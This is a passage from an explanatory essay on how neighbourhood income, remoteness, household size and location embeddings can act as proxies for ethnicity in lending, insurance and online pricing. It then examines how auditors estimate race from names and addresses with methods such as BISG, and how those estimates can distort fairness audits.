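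The area data matter mainly for applicants with thin files. Equifax's New Zealand site gives two typical cases, a newly created file and one that has been inactive for years. Young adults and recent migrants are probably common in the first group. The score also has no direct measure of these applicants' income. Equifax's *What goes into a credit profile* says that an Australian credit score leaves out salary and savings, along with race, religion, gender and dependants. In such a score, neighbourhood income substitutes for the applicant's own income, and any association between neighbourhood income and ethnicity goes uncorrected.

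Equifax's statement that the data normally have no effect or a positive one is only partly reassuring, because lenders use scores to rank applicants. If area data raise the scores of applicants with little credit history in prosperous suburbs and leave other scores unchanged, applicants in poor suburbs can rank lower even though their scores have not dropped. It is unclear how common this is, because Equifax's figures show how often the data are a main influence on a score but do not compare the effect across ethnic groups or between rich and poor areas.

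### British car insurance

The charity Citizens Advice published two pieces of evidence on British car insurance in March 2022. For the first, it analysed 18,000 insurance costs reported by people who sought its help with debt in 2021, according to Insurance Age's *Citizens Advice reveals “shocking” insurance ethnicity penalty*. People of colour paid £250 a year more on average than white people. People in debt are not typical drivers, and a raw average cannot separate the effect of where people live from the effects of their age, car or driving record.

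The second piece of evidence is more relevant here because it compared places. Citizens Advice looked at eight postcodes and found prices at least £280 higher in those where many residents were people of colour than in those with a large white majority. Everyone in the more expensive postcodes paid more, whatever their ethnicity. The charity concluded that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the gap. It estimated that if the pattern held nationally, people of colour would be 13 times as likely as white people to pay the higher prices, at a total cost of at least £213 million a year. However, eight postcodes are a small basis for a national estimate, and four general indicators of risk are a poor substitute for insurers' claims records.

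The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* reports the Financial Conduct Authority's response that firms must be able to assure themselves and the regulator that their risk factors do not result in discrimination. The Association of British Insurers said that its members never use ethnicity, and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if everything else is equal. This is probably true, but it does not answer the charge. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity because everyone in it gets the same treatment. The association's better point was that the charity itself described the research as exploratory.

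A year later, Citizens Advice again found a gap of £250. Its follow-up release, *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*, put the total extra cost in 2022 at £180 million and called for enforcement against firms that could not explain the difference. Its *Discriminatory Pricing* reported that people of colour were three times as likely as white people to cancel their cover because they could no longer afford to keep the car running.

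The regulator's own study, by Barakov and colleagues, finds that expected claims costs rise with the minority share, just as premiums do. This supports the insurers' explanation for at least part of the gap. But expected costs are also model predictions. If a proxy inflates the predictions for some areas, expected costs and premiums will rise there together, so the match between them cannot rule out a proxy effect. The question also arises outside Britain. In Chicago, *B-Fair* (2026) finds that, before any adjustment for risk, liability premiums are highest in the zip codes with the largest minority shares.

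### Tutoring prices by zip code

Lenders and insurers usually treat a poor neighbourhood as a bad sign. A seller that wants to know how much customers will pay has reason to do the opposite, so a different group of people may lose out.

In 2015 the investigative news organisation ProPublica examined what The Princeton Review charged to coach students for the SAT, a university entrance test. Customers had to enter a zip code on the company's website before seeing a price, and the same course cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the zip code. *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service* recorded the price of a smaller online package in 32,989 zip codes. It was $2,760 in 74% of them, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in the remaining 8%, mostly in the Northeast and parts of New York. Local rents and wages do not easily explain these differences, since online students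 everywhere shared the same group of tutors.

ProPublica's reporters found in their statistical analysis, *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, that Asian Americans were 1.8 times as likely as other people to get a higher price, and that residents of high-income zip codes were twice as likely as people with lower incomes. Income alone did not explain the result for Asian Americans. The Oakdale Leader repeats ProPublica's example of a zip code in Flushing, New York, where 70.5% of residents were Asian and median household income was only $41,884.

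The Princeton Review told ProPublica that it set regional prices according to its costs and local competition. According to Fortune (2015), it added that the more expensive areas also had unusually many financial workers, journalists and Democratic voters, as one would expect of places like New York City. The geography fits this account, as do the findings of Reardon and colleagues, who suggest that Asian households live in richer neighbourhoods nationally largely because they are concentrated in richer metropolitan areas. Within the average metropolitan area, their neighbourhoods were about as rich as those of white households with similar incomes, or slightly poorer. The company may well have targeted expensive regions without considering ethnicity, but Asian families were still more likely to face the higher price.

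### Location embeddings

In all these cases the firm uses a figure or place name that an outsider can recognise. Some newer models instead use a location embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a latitude and longitude to summarise what is at that point. Places with similar surroundings get similar lists. An insurer can replace the postcode in its pricing model with these numbers, which also avoids sudden price jumps at postcode boundaries.

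Holvoet and colleagues built a model for insurance that turns a place's coordinates into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the place. For each of almost 96,000 places in Europe, they collected a satellite image and counts of nearby shops, restaurants, schools, health services and other amenities. One part of their network turns the image and counts into a list of numbers, and another produces a list from the coordinates alone. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same place and less similar when they don't. After training, the model needs only the coordinates of an address to produce its embedding. The embeddings improved predictions of French house prices and of flood claims in Belgian postal codes. Holvoet and colleagues call these demonstrations rather than finished pricing applications, but they describe earlier work by Blier-Wong and others that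 used embeddings to model home insurance claims in Canada. Those embeddings were built directly from census data, so they included social facts about each area.

An embedding can pick up such facts even if nobody supplies them. Gursoy (2026) trained one, *CartoVec*, for the north-eastern United States entirely on map data, such as land use, road types and the kinds of business nearby. It still predicted most of six census outcomes better on average than nine alternatives. Gursoy warns that embeddings can encode the social and economic structure of places, and advises fairness checks before anyone uses them for credit or insurance.

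Hendrix and colleagues used six models trained mainly on satellite data to compute embeddings for 82,646 American census tracts, then tested how well the embeddings predicted the tracts' census characteristics in ten states kept out of the training. On average the embeddings explained 41% of the variation in the share of residents from racial or ethnic minorities. They explained only 6% of the variation in unemployment and none of it in a measure of income disparity. These results don't directly show how well embeddings predict average income, but they suggest that an embedding can reveal an area's ethnic make-up much better than some of the economic conditions that a lender might legitimately care about.

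Hendrix and colleagues compare two groups of neighbourhoods in Washington, DC. In the first, 84% of residents are not white, and in the second, 36% are not. The groups have similar poverty rates, at 21% and 24%, but look different in a map of the embeddings. That difference may not reflect anything people would call racial, because the groups also differ in many other ways, including the presence of a university in the second. Hendrix and colleagues could not tell which physical features their models relied on. This is awkward for an insurer that wants to exclude income, because an embedding has no "median income" column to delete.

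Their study concerns health and predicts the composition of whole tracts, not the ethnicity of individuals. Holvoet and colleagues leave measuring how much their own embeddings encode protected attributes to future work. None of the three studies tests how an embedding affects the prices minority customers pay.

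## Remoteness and household size

An outsider can check a remoteness score with a road map, unlike a location embedding. The score also has a clearer link to cost, because longer journeys cost more.

### How Australia measures remoteness

Australia's official index of remoteness is ARIA+. According to the University of Adelaide's *Accessibility/Remoteness Index of Australia (ARIA+)*, scores run from 0 (high accessibility) to 15 (high remoteness) and are based on road distances from more than 12,000 populated places to the nearest centre in each of five population sizes. Population is a proxy for services, which would be much harder to count. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Remoteness classification (ASGS-RA)* explains that a centre is unlikely to offer a full range of services until it has around 250,000 people.

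For each of the five sizes of centre, the researchers divide a place's distance to a centre of that size by the national average. They cap each result at 3, so that one very long distance cannot dominate the score, and add the five together. A town whose five distances are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the average would score 3.2.

The researchers publish the scores as a grid of one-kilometre squares covering the country. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) averages the scores within each of its smallest statistical areas and assigns the area to one of five classes, using the cut-offs listed in ABS's *Remoteness Areas*. The imaginary town would be "outer regional". The table combines these cut-offs with population figures for 2021 from AIHW's *Demographic and social context* and ABS's *Estimates of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* (2023).

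| Class | ARIA+ score | Indigenous share of residents | Share of all Indigenous people | Share of all non-Indigenous people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cities | 0 to 0.2 | 2.2% | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| Inner regional | over 0.2, up to 2.4 | 5.3% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Outer regional | over 2.4, up to 5.92 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 7.7% |
| Remote | over 5.92, up to 10.53 | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Very remote | over 10.53 | 47.1% | 9.4% | 0.4% |

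Indigenous people make up 3.8% of Australia's population but nearly half the residents of very remote areas. They are more than 20 times as likely as other Australians to live in one. Remoteness is therefore a very strong proxy for being Indigenous by Sharma's standard, which judges a variable by its most revealing value. It is a weak proxy when measured by correlation. The correlation between being Indigenous and living in a very remote area is only about 0.2, because so few people live in these areas.

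Marking down remote addresses does not affect most Indigenous applicants, since about 85% of Indigenous people live in cities or regional areas. In very remote areas, however, about half the residents are Indigenous, so an address is a strong indicator of ethnicity. Marking down these addresses also penalises the residents who are not Indigenous.

ARIA+ is a relative measure, so a place can become more remote because other places have grown or gained better roads. Between the 2016 and 2021 editions, areas that were home to about 334,000 people changed remoteness class. Areas with around 154,000 of those people went from "inner regional" to "major cities", while Bourke in New South Wales went from "remote" to "very remote". A firm that used the classes to set prices could have charged these people differently even though they had not moved. Using the ARIA+ score itself would avoid sudden jumps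 between classes, but the score would still change gradually.

### Costs of distance and lack of competition

A firm may have good reasons to charge more in remote places. A courier drives further per parcel, a technician may spend a day on one repair, and a house far from a fire station is likely to suffer more damage before help arrives. A life or health insurer might expect worse outcomes where the nearest hospital is hours away. In principle, the firm can document each of these costs from its own records.

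Remote customers also have fewer places to shop. If the only alternative is an hour's drive away, a seller can charge more without losing much business, even if serving the customer costs nothing extra. This market power produces much the same pattern as real cost differences, with prices rising with distance from the city. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs a case in which the seller and its rivals are in different places, because costs should depend mainly on the customer's distance from the seller, and market power on the customer's distance from the rivals.

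### Staples' online prices

Between September and December 2012 the Wall Street Journal investigated how the office supply chain Staples set prices on its website. Its reporters simulated 20 visits from each of about 42,000 American zip codes and recorded the price of a Swingline stapler. VentureBeat reports that the stapler cost either $15.79 or $14.29, depending on where the customer appeared to be. The biggest factor was whether the customer was within 20 miles of a rival store such as OfficeMax or Office Depot, and customers who were tended to get the lower price. As a result, Staples often showed higher prices to less wealthy customers in rural and urban areas with few shops.

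Seim and Sinkinson (2016), in *Mixed Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, reanalysed the newspaper's data and added their own. The website chose between the high and the low price at random, with odds that depended on the zip code. About 5% of zip codes always got the high price, 7.5% never did, and most got it some of the time.

Distance to the nearest rival store accounted for 40% of the variation in how often a zip code got the high price. Distance to the nearest Staples store accounted for 11%, and adding it to a model that already included the rival's distance barely improved the fit. Each extra mile from a rival raised the chance of the high price by about 0.7 percentage points. One would expect this pattern from market power. It is hard to explain by delivery costs, unless distance to a rival's store measures those costs better than distance to a Staples store.

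In April and May 2013, Seim and Sinkinson ran a second test. The website stored each visitor's estimated zip code in a cookie, which they overwrote with zip codes they chose. They checked 268 products in 21 zip codes eight times each. Roughly half the products had a single price everywhere, and nearly all the rest had two, on average 8% apart. For products with two prices, the zip code explained more than 90% of the variation in which price appeared, and the time of day explained none. Since they had changed only the zip code, this is strong evidence that location itself affected the price.

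Staples and the other companies in the investigation told the Journal that their practices mirrored those of physical shops and reflected the cost of doing business in different places, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*. Seim and Sinkinson's data make this explanation less likely for Staples. In November 2014 they hired people to record the prices of five products at 85 stores in 17 cities. Prices in Staples' own shops had virtually no correlation with how often its website showed the high price in the same zip code, and the rivals' websites did not vary their prices by location. The shop prices cover only five products and were recorded two years after the Journal's investigation, so they do not settle what Staples did in 2012.

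Seim and Sinkinson suggest a model with two kinds of customer to explain why a seller would randomise prices. Loyal customers will pay the high price, while bargain hunters buy only at the low one, and some of them come back later if they do not find a better deal. By showing the high price on some visits and the low price on others, the seller earns more from loyal customers part of the time and still sells to many bargain hunters. When they fitted the model, the estimated share of loyal customers rose with distance from a rival, so some customers counted as loyal may simply have no alternative nearby.

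An online customer's price can rise because a shop closes in the next town. OfficeMax and Office Depot merged in 2013 and planned to close at least 400 of their 1,900 stores. Seim and Sinkinson estimated that the closures gave Staples a reason to raise its average online price, but only slightly, because most of the closed stores had been near another store of the merged chain.

It is less clear whether such pricing generally hurts poorer people. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Big Data* (2016) warns that residents of poor neighbourhoods with few shops could miss the benefit of competition that online shopping should bring. It also cites a 2015 White House report's counter-argument that if disadvantaged groups are more sensitive to price than other customers, a profit-maximising seller should offer them lower prices. This argument holds where sellers compete, but the White House report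 acknowledged that disadvantaged groups may face less competitive markets. In the Staples data, the lack of competition seems to have mattered more than price sensitivity.

Sellers now often know much more about a customer than a zip code. In *Consumer Reports finds customers are seeing different prices for the same rides*, Broderick (2026) describes surveillance pricing, in which companies use data and AI to help determine what customers pay. Different prices for the same ride do not by themselves show that a customer's neighbourhood affects the price, since many other things could. Even so, the New York City Council moved in November 2026 to ban prices that depend on a shopper's personal data, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). If signed, the ban would cover more than eight million residents. Only one other American city had gone as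 far, according to Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation*.

### Broadband offers in American cities

A firm can also charge everyone the same price and deliver less in some neighbourhoods. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) documents this for four American internet providers, AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink. The Markup's reporters looked up a random 10% of the addresses they had collected in each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, on the providers' websites. They gathered about 1.15 million offers in 45 cities between April and October 2022. They excluded rural areas because low population density makes broadband expensive to build there.

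A provider's cheapest plan usually cost the same throughout a city, but its speed varied widely. For $50 a month, CenturyLink offered some homes 200 megabits per second and others in the same city 0.5. AT&T's cheapest plan cost $55, which came to 18 cents per megabit at the best addresses and $71.61 at the worst. AT&T sold upgrades only to homes where the basic offer was already fast.

The reporters classed speeds below 25 megabits as slow and compared how often different kinds of neighbourhood received them. Speeds differed between areas in 38 cities.

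- In 92% of the cities they could compare by income, lower-income areas got slow offers disproportionately often.
- In 66% of those they could compare by race and ethnicity, areas with the smallest white share did.
- In all 22 cities with digitised maps from the 1930s, formerly redlined areas did.

The companies have said that competition and the number of customers who sign up help determine where they upgrade their equipment. The Markup adjusted for such factors with a logistic regression, and the disparities remained in the vast majority of cities. This adjustment may understate the disparities, since people are less likely to sign up for a slow service, and low take-up can then appear to justify it. However, only the companies know what it would have cost to upgrade each street, and an old copper line may be no cheaper to run than a new fibre one.

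AT&T had already attacked earlier research of this kind in a long comment to the Federal Communications Commission, which was preparing a rule on digital discrimination. The company questioned the methods and called a study by a telecom workers' union self-serving because new construction would create work for the union's members. The Markup studied only providers that its early checks had shown charging one price for different speeds. It excluded Comcast, which did not do this, and Charter, which did but whose speeds were all at least 200 megabits per second. Its figures therefore describe four companies rather than the industry. It also recorded advertised speeds, which tend to be higher than those customers get.

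All of these findings could arise without a provider looking at anyone's race or income. A company that upgrades the streets where it expects the most revenue will tend to choose richer ones, and if it charges the same prices everywhere, the effect is much like a surcharge on poor neighbourhoods. The poorly served homes are only a few miles from well-served ones, so distance cannot explain much of the difference in service.

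### Household size and ethnicity

Household size is the number of people who usually live at an address. It varies less than income but differs consistently between ethnic groups.

In the United States, Hispanic households average a little over three people, Asian households just under three, Black households about 2.5 and non-Hispanic white households about 2.4, according to recent Census Bureau figures. The differences were much larger in Britain's 2001 census, in which households headed by a Bangladeshi person averaged 4.5 people, Pakistani households 4.1 and Indian households 3.3, compared with 2.3 for both white British and Black Caribbean households. The British gaps may well have narrowed since then. In Australia's 2021 census, households with at least one Indigenous resident averaged 3.1 people, compared with 2.5 for other households.

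The Australian difference partly reflects age. Children rarely live alone, and 33.1% of Indigenous people were under 15 in 2021, compared with 17.9% of other Australians, according to the ABS. Household size also separates only some minorities from the majority. A British lender, for example, could not use it to distinguish Black Caribbean applicants from white British ones.

Household size is also related to religion. In the 2001 British census, Muslim households averaged 3.8 people, Sikh households 3.6, Hindu households 3.2 and Christian households fewer than 2.5. Household size is even more closely related to marital status and children, partly by definition, since a person who lives alone has no spouse or child at home. A household of five usually includes children. Many people who live alone are old and widowed, so household size is also related to age. American law prohibits discrimination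 based on marital status in lending and familial status in housing, and household size is a proxy for both.

### What household size predicts

Household size is often relevant in its own right. More people take more showers, so a water company can predict water use better if it knows how many people live at an address. Energy use also rises with household size, but less than proportionally, because people can share a heated room and a refrigerator. A supermarket can reasonably expect a family of five to buy more food than a couple.

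A larger household leaves less of the same income for loan repayments, whatever the applicant's ethnicity. If ethnicity is added to a good model of repayment, household size should therefore keep much of its weight. But if groups with larger households also have less savings, and the lender has no data on savings, the weight on household size will partly reflect that difference, as the weight on the district did in the earlier example.

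The count is also a crude measure of what the lender wants to know. Consider three households of four:

- A couple with two young children has two possible earners and two people to support.
- A homeowner with three lodgers supports nobody else and receives rent from three people.
- A working mother with a teenage son and her own retired parents may have one dependant or three, depending on the parents' pensions. The parents may also save her the cost of childcare.

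If a model's only input is household size, it will assign all these four-person households the average risk for that size in its past data, which will mostly reflect the most common type. If three-generation households are rare overall but common in one ethnic group, the model's errors will fall mainly on that group and could either overstate or understate its risk.

### Dividing income by household size

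Many analysts combine income and household size by calculating income per person, which assumes that two people need exactly twice as much as one. Because people who live together share some costs, statisticians usually use an equivalence scale instead. A common one, the modified OECD scale, counts the first adult as 1, each further person aged 14 or over as 0.5 and each younger child as 0.3. Statisticians then divide household income by the total.

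The table applies both methods to three invented households, each with an income of $1,800 a week.

| Household | People | Income per person | Income on the OECD scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | 1 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Couple with two young children | 4 | $450 | $857 |
| The same family with two grandparents | 6 | $300 | $581 |

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose income, adjusted for household size, is below $500. It would refuse both families if it divided income by the number of people, but accept both if it used the OECD scale. The choice of divisor can therefore matter as much as a large change in income.

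Dividing income by household size also affects ethnic groups differently. At the average household sizes in Britain in 2001, a Bangladeshi household would have almost 50% less income per person than a white British household with the same total income. The larger household's budget is under more pressure, but simple division exaggerates the difference.

The calculation can also fail if the lender divides one person's income among housemates who don't depend on it. A tenant who earns $1,800 a week and shares a house with three other working adults has all $1,800 for herself. Dividing that by the four people at her address makes her appear as poor as the family with two children. Asking how many people depend on her income would measure her means more accurately, though it would also reveal more about her family.

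### How weak proxies combine

Neighbourhood income, remoteness and household size each give different information about a person, so combining them can reveal much more than using any one alone. The FTC report cites a study that measured the same effect with other data. Kosinski and colleagues (2013) used people's Facebook "Likes" to predict personal traits. Their model could distinguish users by ethnic origin in 95% of cases and Christians from Muslims in 82%, an accuracy that hardly any single "Like" would allow.

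A small calculation shows how this could work with three variables. The figures for remoteness are the official Australian ones, and the rest are invented. Suppose that living in a low-income neighbourhood is twice as common among Indigenous people as among others, and living in a household of five or more is three times as common. Living in an outer regional area is about 2.5 times as common (19.0% against 7.7%). If the three facts are independent within each group, a lender can multiply the odds:

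odds that an applicant is Indigenous = 0.04 × 2.5 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, or a probability of about 37%

The 0.04 is the starting point, the ratio of Indigenous to other people in the whole population.

| What the lender knows | Probability that the applicant is Indigenous |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 7% |
| Outer regional area | 9% |
| Household of five or more | 11% |
| Low-income neighbourhood and household of five or more | 19% |
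| All three | 37% |

No single fact raises the probability much above one in ten, but together the three raise it to 37%. Without remoteness, it would still be almost one in five. The three facts probably overlap, however. If large households are concentrated in low-income neighbourhoods within each group, household size partly repeats what the lender already knows from neighbourhood income, and the true probability is lower than 37%.

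Even a simple model can combine proxies in this way. Logistic regression adds the effects of its inputs on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying odds. A more flexible model can also weight the same household size differently in different places. Five people at one address near a city university may be students, while five in a remote community are more likely to be relatives.

The earlier formula gives the effect on scores. Suppose Indigenous applicants default 4 percentage points more often than others with the same three characteristics, for reasons the lender does not measure. Compared with a model that gave everyone the national average share of this gap, the lender's model would add 4 × (0.37 − 0.04), or about 1.3 points, to the predicted risk of an applicant with all three characteristics. If the lender knew only that an applicant had an outer regional address, the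 model would add 0.2 points. Nearly two thirds of the applicants who get the 1.3-point increase would not be Indigenous.

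## Estimating race from names and addresses

To compare how a model treats ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know each person's group, but often has no record of it. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race, except in mortgage applications, and most insurers do not have the information either. Auditors therefore estimate it from names and addresses, multiplying the odds in the same way that raised the chance that an applicant was Indigenous from 4% to 37%.

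A federal regulator relied partly on these estimates to obtain a $98 million settlement from the car lender Ally, according to Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted a rule that would require life insurers to use them too.

### How BISG works

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The analyst first looks up how people with a given surname divide by race, which the US Census Bureau publishes for surnames that occur at least 100 times. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to adjust these shares for where the person lives:

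P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ (the sum of this product over all groups)

P(area | group) is the share of the group's members who live in the area. In the two-district example, 86% of group A and 31% of group B live in the low-income district. The people with a particular surname might be 40% group A and 60% group B.

| District | Product for A | Product for B | Chance of A |
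|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 0.40 × 0.857 = 0.343 | 0.60 × 0.308 = 0.185 | 65% |
| High-income | 0.40 × 0.143 = 0.057 | 0.60 × 0.692 = 0.415 | 12% |

Two people with the same surname get very different estimates because of their addresses.

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each product by one more term, the share of the group's members who have the person's first name. If the first name is twice as common in group A as in group B, the chance that the person belongs to group A rises to 79% in the low-income district and to 22% in the high-income one.

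Multiplying in this way is correct only if names and areas are unrelated within each racial group. They are often related, because relatives who share a surname may live near each other and the census categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a high income. They report that the probabilities are still generally quite accurate in practice.

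### Accuracy by group

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters with driving licences, who had reported their race when they registered, and labelled each voter with the most probable group. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but accuracy varied greatly between groups.

| Self-reported group | Labelled correctly | Labelled white |
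|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 41% |

Almost a third of Black voters got the label "white", and 22% of the people labelled Black were white.

Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, compared methods on 981,288 voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. BISG was right for 82% of the people it could score and BIFSG for 86%. The software they used gave no BISG estimate for 10% of voters and no BIFSG estimate for 22%, because their names were missing from its lists. Among people who were not white, BISG labelled 28% as white and BIFSG 31%. Adding first names therefore does not seem to have reduced this error, although the two figures cover somewhat different people. The company's own model, which the paper presents, labelled 18% as white.

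Chalavadi and colleagues cite a finding by Argyle and Barber that BISG often labels members of minorities as white if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. This matters for an audit because affluent people are also more likely to get a loan.

### Labels and probabilities

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 applicants who all have the surname above. The low-income district has about 343 members of group A and 185 of group B, and the high-income district has about 57 and 415. If the auditor labels everyone with a more than 50% chance of being in group A as A, every applicant in the low-income district is labelled A and everyone else is labelled B. The auditor then records the difference between districts as a difference between groups. The lender's scores are 12.4% in one district and 4.4% in the other, so the gap between groups appears to be 8 points. The true gap is 4.4 points, because many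 people live in the district where their group is the minority.

The auditor could instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each resident of the low-income district as 65% of a member of A and 35% of a member of B.

| Gap between A and B, in percentage points | True | With labels | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's scores | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Actual default rates | 7.3 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

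Probabilities give the right gap in scores, since the lender gives everyone in a district the same score. They understate the gap in defaults because members of A default more often than members of B in the same district, and the weights spread that difference over both groups. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the size of the error for each group:

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between membership and outcome among people with the same name and area) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

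For group A's default rate, this error is −1.7 points. The error would be zero if membership and outcome were unrelated among people with the same name and area. An audit of a model's scores would meet this condition automatically if the auditor estimated race from every input the model uses, but BISG uses only name and area.

The error from labels is harder to predict because it has two sources. Labels overstate a gap if members of the disadvantaged group do worse in areas where their group predominates than elsewhere. They tend to understate it if members of that group do worse than their neighbours. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves the disadvantaged group more often than its neighbours at every income level. The group's overall approval rate is still 10 points lower because more of its members live in the poor area, and using labels makes the gap appear to be 46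 points.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race. They estimated race from location alone because the public data contain no surnames. Using labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using probabilities understated them. Raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label. An auditor without self-reported data cannot tell which threshold is best.

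Other studies confirm that probabilities can substantially understate gaps. McCartan and colleagues found that the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters in North Carolina was 54.6 percentage points, while the standard estimate was 24.1. In small-business lending, Greenwald and colleagues estimated an approval gap of 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points when they estimated race from photographs.

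Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show in *ℓBISG* that, within a single area, estimated race labels shrink the measured gap between groups in proportion to the error rate, provided that names do not predict the outcome among people of the same race. If 20% of the people labelled A belong to B and 10% of those labelled B belong to A, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. The overstatement that Chen and colleagues found comes from comparing people across areas.

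### The circularity problem

When an auditor uses BISG to test whether a location variable acts as a proxy for race, the race estimates themselves depend on location. Among the 1,000 applicants with the same surname, those labelled "A" are exactly those who live in the low-income district, so no regression could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the district. With many surnames, the two groups are no longer identical, but they still overlap heavily.

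Xin and colleagues show how this can affect a real comparison. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code. Any racial gap in these premiums must therefore come from zip code, age or gender. They then compared the gaps based on self-reported race with those based on BIFSG labels, which also depend on zip code. The middle column shows the gap they would expect if each mislabelled person paid the average premium for their true group.

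| Extra premium compared with white drivers | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing groups | BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The labels overstated the Black–white gap by 29%, although mixing the groups through mislabelling should have shrunk it by about a third. This is probably because the mislabelled people were not typical of their groups. White residents of mainly Black zip codes tend to be labelled "Black", and they pay the premiums of those zip codes. When Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, the labels still overstated the gap by about 31%. Without controls, the labels understated the gap for Asian drivers by 14%.

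Xin and colleagues prove that mislabelling people's race must shrink the estimated differences between groups if the errors in each direction balance. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced. That slightly overstates the balance, since 140,000 Black voters were labelled white and only 82,000 white voters were labelled Black.

Regressing the outcome on each person's probability of belonging to each group, a common method, does not solve the problem. Among the 1,000 applicants, scores differ by 8 points between people with a 65% chance of belonging to A and people with a 12% chance. The regression therefore implies a gap of 8 ÷ 0.53, or about 15 points, between people certain to belong to A and people certain to belong to B. The true gap is 4.4 points, and no two scores in the data differ by more than 8.

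Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, prove that this regression gives the right answer if names and locations affect the outcome only through race. That condition fails whenever a lender uses location directly. They cite simulations by Pace in which the method worked when a lender added a fee based on race but was materially wrong when the fee depended on the median income of the applicant's neighbourhood, which is the case an auditor of neighbourhood income needs to get right.

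### Using surnames to separate race from place

Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames alone. This removes the direct circularity but makes the estimates noisier, because surnames carry less information. In partly simulated data on Los Angeles mortgages, their approach cut the typical error in the Black–white approval ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. They also adjusted the probabilities for income and replaced the weighting method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would come from dropping location.

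McCartan and colleagues keep location but compare people with different surnames in the same area. Suppose that in the low-income district 90% of people with one surname belong to group A and 20% of people with another do. The default rates for the two surnames would be 13.6% and 10.8%. Dividing the 2.8-point difference by the difference in group share, 0.7, gives 4 points, the true gap between the groups within the district. The auditor can then add up the results across districts.

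Their full method, BIRDiE, applies this idea to thousands of surnames at once. It estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points, much closer to the true 54.6 than the standard method's 24.1. It depends on the assumption that surnames do not predict the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. The Gupta example shows how this assumption can fail, and it would also fail if lenders discriminated by surname. For testing a location variable, though, it is much easier to defend than the assumption that location has no effect of its own.

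### Reporting bounds

An auditor can also avoid these assumptions and report every gap that fits the data. Kallus and colleagues prove that names and addresses generally cannot determine a gap exactly, however many records the auditor has. If p is the chance that people with a given name and area belong to group A, and d is their default rate, the share who both belong to A and default must lie between these limits:

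max(0, p + d − 1) and min(p, d)

Adding up the limits over all names and areas gives the narrowest range that the data can support. About 88 of the 1,000 applicants default. It is possible that all of them belong to A or that none do, so the gap could be anywhere from 21.9 points in one direction to 14.6 points in the other.

Kallus and colleagues got similarly inconclusive results for real mortgage approvals. They used county, income or both to estimate race, and every range included both the true gap and zero. Adding surnames and using smaller areas would probably have narrowed the ranges. In a medical example, genetic data that strongly predicted both ethnicity and the right dose of a drug were enough to determine the direction of one gap. A wide range doesn't help a regulator decide whether to act, but it shows how much a single estimate depends on its assumptions.

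### Collecting or matching self-reported data

Asking people their race avoids the circularity. Chen and colleagues note that American lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, if the lenders use the answers only to check compliance. But many people may decline. Mortgage lenders must report race, yet applicants do not have to give it, and Chalavadi and colleagues say a substantial share of records lack it. If the people who decline differ from those who answer, the measured gap will be wrong for a different reason.

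A trusted third party could instead match a firm's records to self-reported data held elsewhere and return only the overall results, so the firm would never learn any customer's race. Xin and colleagues discuss this option, which a British government report has also explored. Suitable data exist in some places, such as North Carolina's voter file, although that file omits people who have not registered. An auditor could also use a matched sample of even a few thousand customers to measure how far off BISG's estimates are for that firm.

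European privacy law still applies when a firm estimates ethnicity instead of asking for it. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that an inferred ethnicity is sensitive personal data even when the inference is wrong, and that a surname or postcode can become sensitive when a firm uses it to make the inference. The EU's AI Act allows firms to process such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only where strictly necessary. To justify estimating ethnicity, a firm would therefore have to compare it with the alternatives, including asking people directly.

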